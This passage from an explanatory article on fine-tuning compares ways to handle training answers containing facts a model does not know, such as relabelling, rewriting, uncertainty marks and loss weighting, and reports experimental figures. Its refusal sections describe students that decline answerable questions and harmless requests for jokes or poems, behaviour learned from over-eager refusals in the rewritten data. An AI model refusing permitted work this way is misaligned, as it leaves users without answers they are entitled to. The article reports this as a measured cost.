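| SliCK | Generated answers | A question-answer pair | 170 short answers |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | A question-answer pair | Nothing |
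| CCP | Token probabilities | A claim | Nothing |
| NOVA | Generated answers and internal activity | A prompt and its whole answer | 10 full answers |
| Recall test | Generated answers | A claim | 10 short answers |

A developer who fine-tunes through a company's online service may have none of this access, because such services often offer only models that have already been fine-tuned. Testing one of those models would be a poor substitute if the earlier fine-tuning changed what it can recall.

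For long answers, the filter has to check each claim separately, since one answer often mixes known and unknown claims. The student should be asked about each claim in several ways, and at least some of the questions should target only the new information. For the Warsaw claim, that would have meant naming the city and asking for the year.

The score should be graded, because dividing facts into known and unknown hides partial knowledge, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge about their own division. The share of answers that support a claim and the share that contradict it would together distinguish facts the student usually recalls from those it has never encountered and those it has wrong. Ten answers per claim are too few for a precise score, so a developer could sample more answers for borderline claims and fewer for those where the first answers all agree.

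Any threshold on this score needs its own validation. The check that Gekhman and colleagues used also works for other methods. A developer labels a held-out set of facts, fine-tunes the student on different facts, and measures how often it gets the held-out facts labeled unknown right. This identifies known facts that were mislabeled as unknown. To find the threshold at which harm begins, the developer also has to train students on data filtered at several thresholds and compare them.

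A developer has to repeat this process for each new base model but can reuse the claims and questions, which depend only on the training answers. In the recall test, producing the claims and questions accounts for $29.62 of the $43.98 cost. Reusing them leaves only the new model's answers, the judgments on them and any rewriting to pay for.

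## What to do with answers the student does not know

Once a developer has found the facts that a student lacks, the next choice is what to do with the answers that contain them. Early stopping, self-distillation and freezing part of the network leave the answers alone and change how the student trains. Other treatments change the answers themselves, or how strongly the student learns from them. For the question "Where is Benedict located?", the options are:

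| Treatment | What the student trains on |
| --- | --- |
| Keep | "Hubbard County" |
| Drop | Nothing |
| Relabel | "I don't know" |
| Rewrite | Only the claims the student knows, or a refusal if too little is left |
| Mark | "Hubbard County", followed by a sign that the claim is uncertain |
| Weaken | "Hubbard County", with a smaller weight in the loss |

To compare these approaches fairly, a developer needs to know how often the student still answers correctly, how often it answers incorrectly, and how often it declines. Most of the studies emphasize a single score, but readers can usually work out the rest from the published figures.

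### Replacing the answer with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues took the mixture that was half Known and half Unknown, replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know", and trained PaLM 2-S as before. At early stopping, the student correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it attempted, compared with 43.0% for a student trained on the original answers.

The two accuracies cover different questions. The ordinary student answered the whole test, while the relabelled student answered only 58.7% of it and presumably left out many of the hardest questions. Multiplying accuracy by the share answered puts both students on the same scale, in percent of all test questions:

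| Student | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers, early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Relabelled, early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Original answers, 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| Relabelled, 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At early stopping, the relabelled student's share of right answers was 6.7 points lower than the ordinary student's, and its share of wrong answers was 34.6 points lower. It may not have been more accurate than the ordinary student on the 58.7% of questions it chose to answer. If all the ordinary student's right answers were to those questions, that student would have been 73% accurate on them.

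Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point, an "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, the relabelled student scores higher whenever c is above about 0.19. For most factual uses, a wrong answer probably does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Relabelling also reduced the damage from long training. Between early stopping and 50 epochs, the share of right answers fell by 4.2 points for the ordinary student and 1.9 points for the relabelled one. Both explanations of the damage predict this, because the relabelled student has no new facts to store and is not trained to guess.

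Dropping the Unknown pairs also prevents most of the damage that occurs late in training, but it doesn't teach the student to decline to answer. Even with early stopping, a student trained that way would have answered more than half of the test questions wrong.

R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an earlier method of the same kind. It sorts the training questions by whether the base model can answer them, keeps the correct answer in both cases, and adds an expression of uncertainty after the answers to questions the model can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues note that their result agrees with that earlier work, where accuracy was also higher on the questions the student attempted.

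Relabelling works best when a question asks for a single fact. Relabelling a biography with three unknown details and fifteen known ones would remove all eighteen. The labels also have to match what the student doesn't know, as the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues showed.

### Removing the unknown claims from longer answers

Becker and colleagues compared four ways of adapting long answers to a student's knowledge. They applied each to the Open Assistant data and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the result for five epochs.

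- FLAME, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces the human answer with one that the base model writes itself. It keeps the human answer where the prompt needs no factual knowledge, as in a request for a summary.
- Uncertain-claim removal, from Wu and colleagues, keeps the human answer but cuts the claims that the base model finds uncertain, judging by token probabilities.
- Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's own answer. The base model first expands its draft, then GPT-4o mini checks each claim against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported ones.
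- Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer, applies the recall test to each claim, and has GPT-5 mini remove whatever depends on a claim that failed.

Both rewriting methods replace the answer with a refusal if too little of it remains to answer the prompt. The table gives results for 500 biographies. The numbers of false claims are estimates from the other columns.

| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share of claims true | FActScore |
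| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human answers, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Uncertain claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME did not help, probably because a base model's own answers contain its false beliefs and guesses. Checking those answers against evidence helped, but a student trained on the checked answers made fewer true claims, because they left out anything the base model knew but did not write. Without the expansion step, the number of true claims fell further, to 2,453.

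Removing uncertain claims improved the student's answers with the smallest trade-off. The student trained this way made almost as many true claims as the ordinary student and about a third fewer false ones, without refusing more often. Recall Rewrite cut false claims by nearly four-fifths but also halved the number of true ones.

#### The effect of refusals on the scores

Excluding its 252 refusals, which count as fully supported, Recall Rewrite has a FActScore of about 52, compared with 34 for the ordinary student, though the two averages cover different sets of people.

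Becker and colleagues also compared the two students on the 248 people about whom both wrote a biography. The ordinary student made 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per person, and the Recall Rewrite student made 10.3 and 8.0. About 48.5% of the ordinary student's claims were true, compared with 56.3% of the Recall Rewrite student's. Limiting the comparison to these people reduces Recall Rewrite's advantage from 20 percentage points to about 8.

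Most of the refusals were justified. The ordinary student wrote about 248 of the 252 people whom the other student refused to describe. For 224 of them, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer, and only 1 of its 22 claims about her was true. It was mostly right about one of the 248, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

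Refusals were less reliable on WildHalu, the test that covers subjects other than people. Recall Rewrite refused 55 of 500 prompts, including 8 that the ordinary student answered mostly correctly. One of the 8 was about the blood thinner Lovenox, and all 21 claims in the ordinary student's answer were true.

Much of Recall Rewrite's lead over uncertain-claim removal also comes from the refusals in its training data. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of the 302 refusals, the trained model made 2,989 true claims on biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were true, both lower than with uncertain-claim removal. A stricter recall rule, which kept only 53.6% of the claims that needed knowledge, raised these figures to 3,198 and 49.8%, but it reduced the number of true claims on WildHalu from 6,006 to 5,206.

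#### False refusals and general ability

UnknownBench tests refusals directly by mixing answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, and others are about things that don't exist. Becker and colleagues report how many unanswerable questions a student refused and what share of its refusals were correct. Since each test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, we can also calculate the share of answerable questions it refused from these two figures.

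| Unanswerable questions about | Ordinary student: unanswerable refused | Ordinary student: answerable refused | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable refused | Recall Rewrite: answerable refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False premises (FalseQA) | 57% | 12% | 64% | 23% |
| Invented concepts (NEC) | 44% | 12% | 66% | 27% |
| Nouns swapped for invented ones (RefuNQ) | 51% | 24% | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 score (which combines the two reported figures) on all three tests. But its overall accuracy changed little, falling from 72.6% to 70.8% on false premises and rising by 3.8 and 2.6 points on the other two tests. The student mainly refused more often, whether or not the question was answerable. The last column may overstate its mistakes, because this student may not be able to answer every answerable question.

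The ordinary student refused about half of the unanswerable questions but only 4 biographies. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models.

General ability changed only slightly. The ordinary student averaged 69.8 across tests of coding, school mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions, and Recall Rewrite averaged 68.9. The mathematics score fell from 83.6 to 81.3, but no answer contained a refusal, and FLAME's score fell by the same amount.

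The instruction-following score fell from 57.5 to 54.3, entirely because of refusals. The student refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and opinions. On prompts where its reply contained no refusal, the two students scored almost the same (56.3% and 56.5%).

The student learned these refusals from its training data. GPT-5 mini had replaced the answers to prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals, although a joke needs few facts. In 7 of the 302 refusals it had removed no claims, and in 114 it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge. Becker and colleagues suggest allowing a refusal only when at least one claim has failed the test.

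Other rewrites were closer to the intended result. The median rewritten answer kept 97% of its original length. In an answer about woodchucks, GPT-5 mini changed "one pound of vegetation" to "a modest amount" and adjusted the conclusion to match. But it also reorganized working code after one claim about the programming language failed, and it left a question about "the song" in another answer after deleting every mention of which song it was.

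### Use in full training pipelines

Meta was an early large-scale user of these ideas. According to Gekhman and colleagues, it drew on findings of this kind when it instruction-tuned its Llama 3 models in 2024, and kept the examples consistent with what the models had learned in pre-training.

Alibaba's finished version of Qwen 3 4B shows that a student can refuse often and still produce many true claims. It refused 243 of the 500 biographies, nearly as many as Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite student, but produced 6,100 true claims, more than twice as many as that student. Its share of true claims was also higher, at 60.5%. Alibaba has not released its training data or the version after SFT, so outsiders can't tell which stage produced this result, or whether the developers selected for known facts.

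Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, using only SFT on their small dataset, and compared the resulting student with the official version, which had gone through all its training stages. On WildHalu, the student's FActScore was 82.5, higher than the official version's 78.4. On biographies, it scored 56.6, well above the 35.2 of an ordinary student but below the official version's 72.4. The researchers did not test whether later training stages would add to the gains from Recall Rewrite.

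### Keeping the fact and marking it as uncertain

Removing niche details tends to make a student less helpful. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues developed UNIT, which leaves the original answer unchanged and adds a "reflection" section at the end listing the claims the base model was uncertain about. The student learns to answer in full and then warn the reader about specific claims.

Across nine combinations of LFRQA and LIMA, the main answer, judged without its reflection, was not significantly more or less truthful or helpful overall with UNIT than with ordinary fine-tuning. The one large exception was training on LIMA alone, where the share of true claims on WildHalu was 67.6% with UNIT and 77.4% without it.

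The students' warnings were barely better than guessing at identifying false claims, with a balanced accuracy between 50.5% and 54.7%. A hypothetical student that flagged 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones would score 54%. A reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss most of the errors and spend time on many correct claims.

The students were better at flagging claims that were uncertain according to their own probabilities, with balanced accuracies of roughly 59% to 72% whenever the training data included LFRQA. So they learned to report this measure of uncertainty, but it predicts poorly which claims are false.

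### Training less on unknown answers

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) combines an uncertainty mark with a smaller training weight. Its researchers work at NAVER Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST. Their method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, first asks the base model each training question five times, with different solved examples in the prompt each time. A judge model compares the answers with the reference, and the share that are right is the knowledge score k. The pair's weight in training is

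w = (5k + 1) / 6

A pair has a weight of 1 if the student answers correctly in all five samples, and 1/6 if it never does. If it never does, a special token meaning "I don't know" follows the correct answer, so the student would train on "Hubbard County" plus the token, with a weight of 1/6. Five samples give only a rough score, since a student that answers correctly 20% of the time has a 33% chance of getting all five wrong.

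The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of questions and compared the method with R-Tuning, using the same token to express uncertainty in both. A flagged answer in the table is one that includes this token. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Questions | Method | Answers right | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General (HaluEval) | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 50.2% | about 90% |
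| General (HaluEval) | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 11.4% | about 56% |
| Medical (MedQA) | R-Tuning | 19.7% | 75.3% | about 90% |
| Medical (MedQA) | Knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 21.6% | about 51% |
| Science (SciQ) | R-Tuning | 64.6% | 44.4% | about 74% |
| Science (SciQ) | Knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 3.7% | about 22% |

Knowledge weighting produced far fewer unnecessary warnings than R-Tuning but missed many more errors. On the science questions, it failed to flag nearly four-fifths of the wrong answers. R-Tuning produced so many warnings on the medical questions that a warning was little help in judging whether a particular answer was wrong.

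Catching errors adds little to the paper's combined score. The combined score multiplies a score that rewards flags on wrong answers by one that penalizes flags on right answers, and averages the product over a range of rewards and penalties. If a student never flags anything, both scores equal its accuracy. Ordinary SFT, which got 62.7% of the science questions right, would therefore score 39.3, slightly more than the 38.1 for knowledge weighting. On the other two sets, knowledge weighting would lead by 11.3 to 9.6 and by 4.3 to 4.2.

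The weights seem useful even without the token. Average accuracy over the three sets was 38.0% with ordinary SFT, 39.2% with the weights alone, and 37.0% with both weights and token. Qwen 2.5 3B also did best with the weights alone. Training Llama only on questions it already knew gave about 36.9%, perhaps because this removes so much data. On MedQA, 67% of the training questions had a knowledge score of 0. The differences are small, and these short-answer tests don't show how weighting affects long answers.

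#### PRISM

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, weaken the training signal on particular words instead of whole answers. They mark the words that state facts and give each sentence a risk score r, from 0 if its facts are well supported to 1 if they are not. A sentence inherits any higher risk from an earlier sentence on which it depends. For the marked words, training adds a penalty proportional to

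− r · log(1 − p)

where p is the student's probability for the target word. The penalty lowers p and shifts probability to the other words, in proportion to what the student already gives them. A mask keeps it away from words that state no facts.

The penalty applies only if the target word is the student's most likely word and would remain so after its probability fell from p to (1 − r) · p, where r is the risk. In an invented example, the target has a probability of 0.8 and the second most likely word has 0.15. With a risk of 0.25, the target would fall to 0.6 and the second word would rise to 0.30, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.9, the target would fall to 0.08 and no longer be the most likely word, so the penalty doesn't apply. At a risk of 1 the condition can never hold, so the least supported facts are never penalized.

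PRISM would also do little about "Hubbard County". The risk score depends on how well a claim is supported, so a true and verified answer gets a low score whether or not the student knows it. A target with a probability of 0.001 is also far from the student's first choice. The student would therefore train on it at full strength until it had largely learned the answer.

Xu and colleagues trained three base models on real chat prompts with answers by DeepSeek-V3. They report averages, in percent, over three factual tests and four general ones.

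| Base model | Factual tests, SFT | Factual tests, PRISM | General tests, SFT | General tests, PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 4B | 74.0 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 73.0 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.9 | 47.3 | 48.0 |

These gains provide little evidence about facts that a student lacks, because none of the three factual tests is closed-book. In two of them, the students had five retrieved passages to read with each question, and the third measures whether a reply agrees with a supplied text. With Qwen 3 4B, keeping the mask but removing the conditions on the student's first choice gave averages of 73.8 and 75.0, slightly below ordinary SFT.

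### When the student needs the facts

None of these treatments suits a developer who needs the assistant to supply the unknown facts, such as a company whose assistant has to answer questions about its own products. Becker and colleagues argue that SFT is a poor way to teach such facts, because a model needs to be trained on many texts containing a fact to learn it reliably, and SFT uses comparatively little data. They recommend retrieval, which puts relevant documents in the prompt, or continued pre-training, which resumes the first stage of training on new text.

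Retrieval removes the mismatch by letting the student read what the demonstrator knew. In the experiments with knowledge weighting, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports that adding a relevant passage to the prompt cut the share of right answers with unnecessary warnings from 11.4% to 3.5% on the general questions, and from 3.7% to 1.4% on the science questions. However, the share of warnings that were justified fell from 92.1% to 68.6% on the general questions. The students had trained without passages, so a developer who plans to use retrieval should probably include documents in the SFT prompts too.

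The training answers must then agree with the documents. Becker and colleagues cite work on climate questions in which removing answers that contradicted or went beyond the retrieved text made the student more faithful to it. The principle is the same as for removing unknown claims, but the limit is what the prompt contains rather than what the student knows.

Retrieval suits facts that change often or need a source, such as prices and regulations, as long as the search finds the right document. Continued pre-training makes more sense for a large, stable body of knowledge that the student has to combine freely, or when the student must work without search. After this training, the developer can repeat the knowledge test and keep the SFT answers whose facts the student has learned. But the student may forget old facts as it learns new ones, as the small models of Zucchet and colleagues did,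 so the developer should also test whether it still knows what it knew before.

### An example with 1,000 answers

In this hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 answers, all rated at least 4 out of 5, and has tested which of their claims the base model gets right.

| Type of answer | Number | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs almost no outside facts, such as a joke or a summary of a supplied text | 250 | Keep |
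| The student can produce every claim, at least some of the time | 330 | Keep |
| The student knows the main point but lacks some details | 290 | Remove the unknown details |
| The student lacks the fact that the question asks for | 80 | Replace with "I don't know" |
| The assistant will need these facts in use | 50 | Add the relevant documents to the prompt |

The second group includes facts that the student recalls only sometimes, because MaybeKnown pairs were the most useful in the short-answer experiments. Dropping every answer with an unknown claim would remove 420 of the 1,000 answers, many of them among the most detailed. Relabelling all 420 would teach the student to decline questions even when it knows most of the answer.

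In the third group, the developer could mark the unknown details instead of removing them. This preserves more detail in the answers, but it is worthwhile only if the student learns to flag the right claims, which it barely did in the experiments with UNIT. If few good answers are left after filtering, the developer can replace some of the removed ones with answers from a larger pool, ranked by both quality and familiarity.

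The number of "I don't know" answers needs tuning because the number of refusals in training strongly affected how often Becker and colleagues' students refused. The developer could train one student on all 80 and others on 20 or 40, then compare them. None of the 80 should replace a creative answer or one whose claims all passed the test.

The developer also needs a control, a student trained on the 1,000 original answers for the same number of steps. Suppose both students then take a test of 1,000 new questions, of which the base model knew 600 and didn't know 400. The results might look like this:

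| Measure | Original answers | Treated answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on known facts | 570 of 600 (95%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| False refusals on known facts | 0 of 600 (0%) | 48 of 600 (8%) |
| Errors on unknown facts | 388 of 400 (97%) | 112 of 400 (28%) |
| Coverage (questions answered) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 672 of 1,000 (67%) |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 582 of 1,000 (58%) | 548 of 672 (82%) |

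The first two rows show that the student now fails on 30 more questions that the base model could answer, and that the increase comes from refusals rather than wrong answers. The last row alone would make the treatment look like a pure gain. If the false refusals are too harmful, the developer can reduce the number of "I don't know" answers and accept more errors on unknown facts.

For long answers, the developer should count true and false claims separately and compare the students on subjects that both wrote about. A second control, trained on answers with the same number of claims removed at random, would show how much of any difference comes from training on shorter answers.
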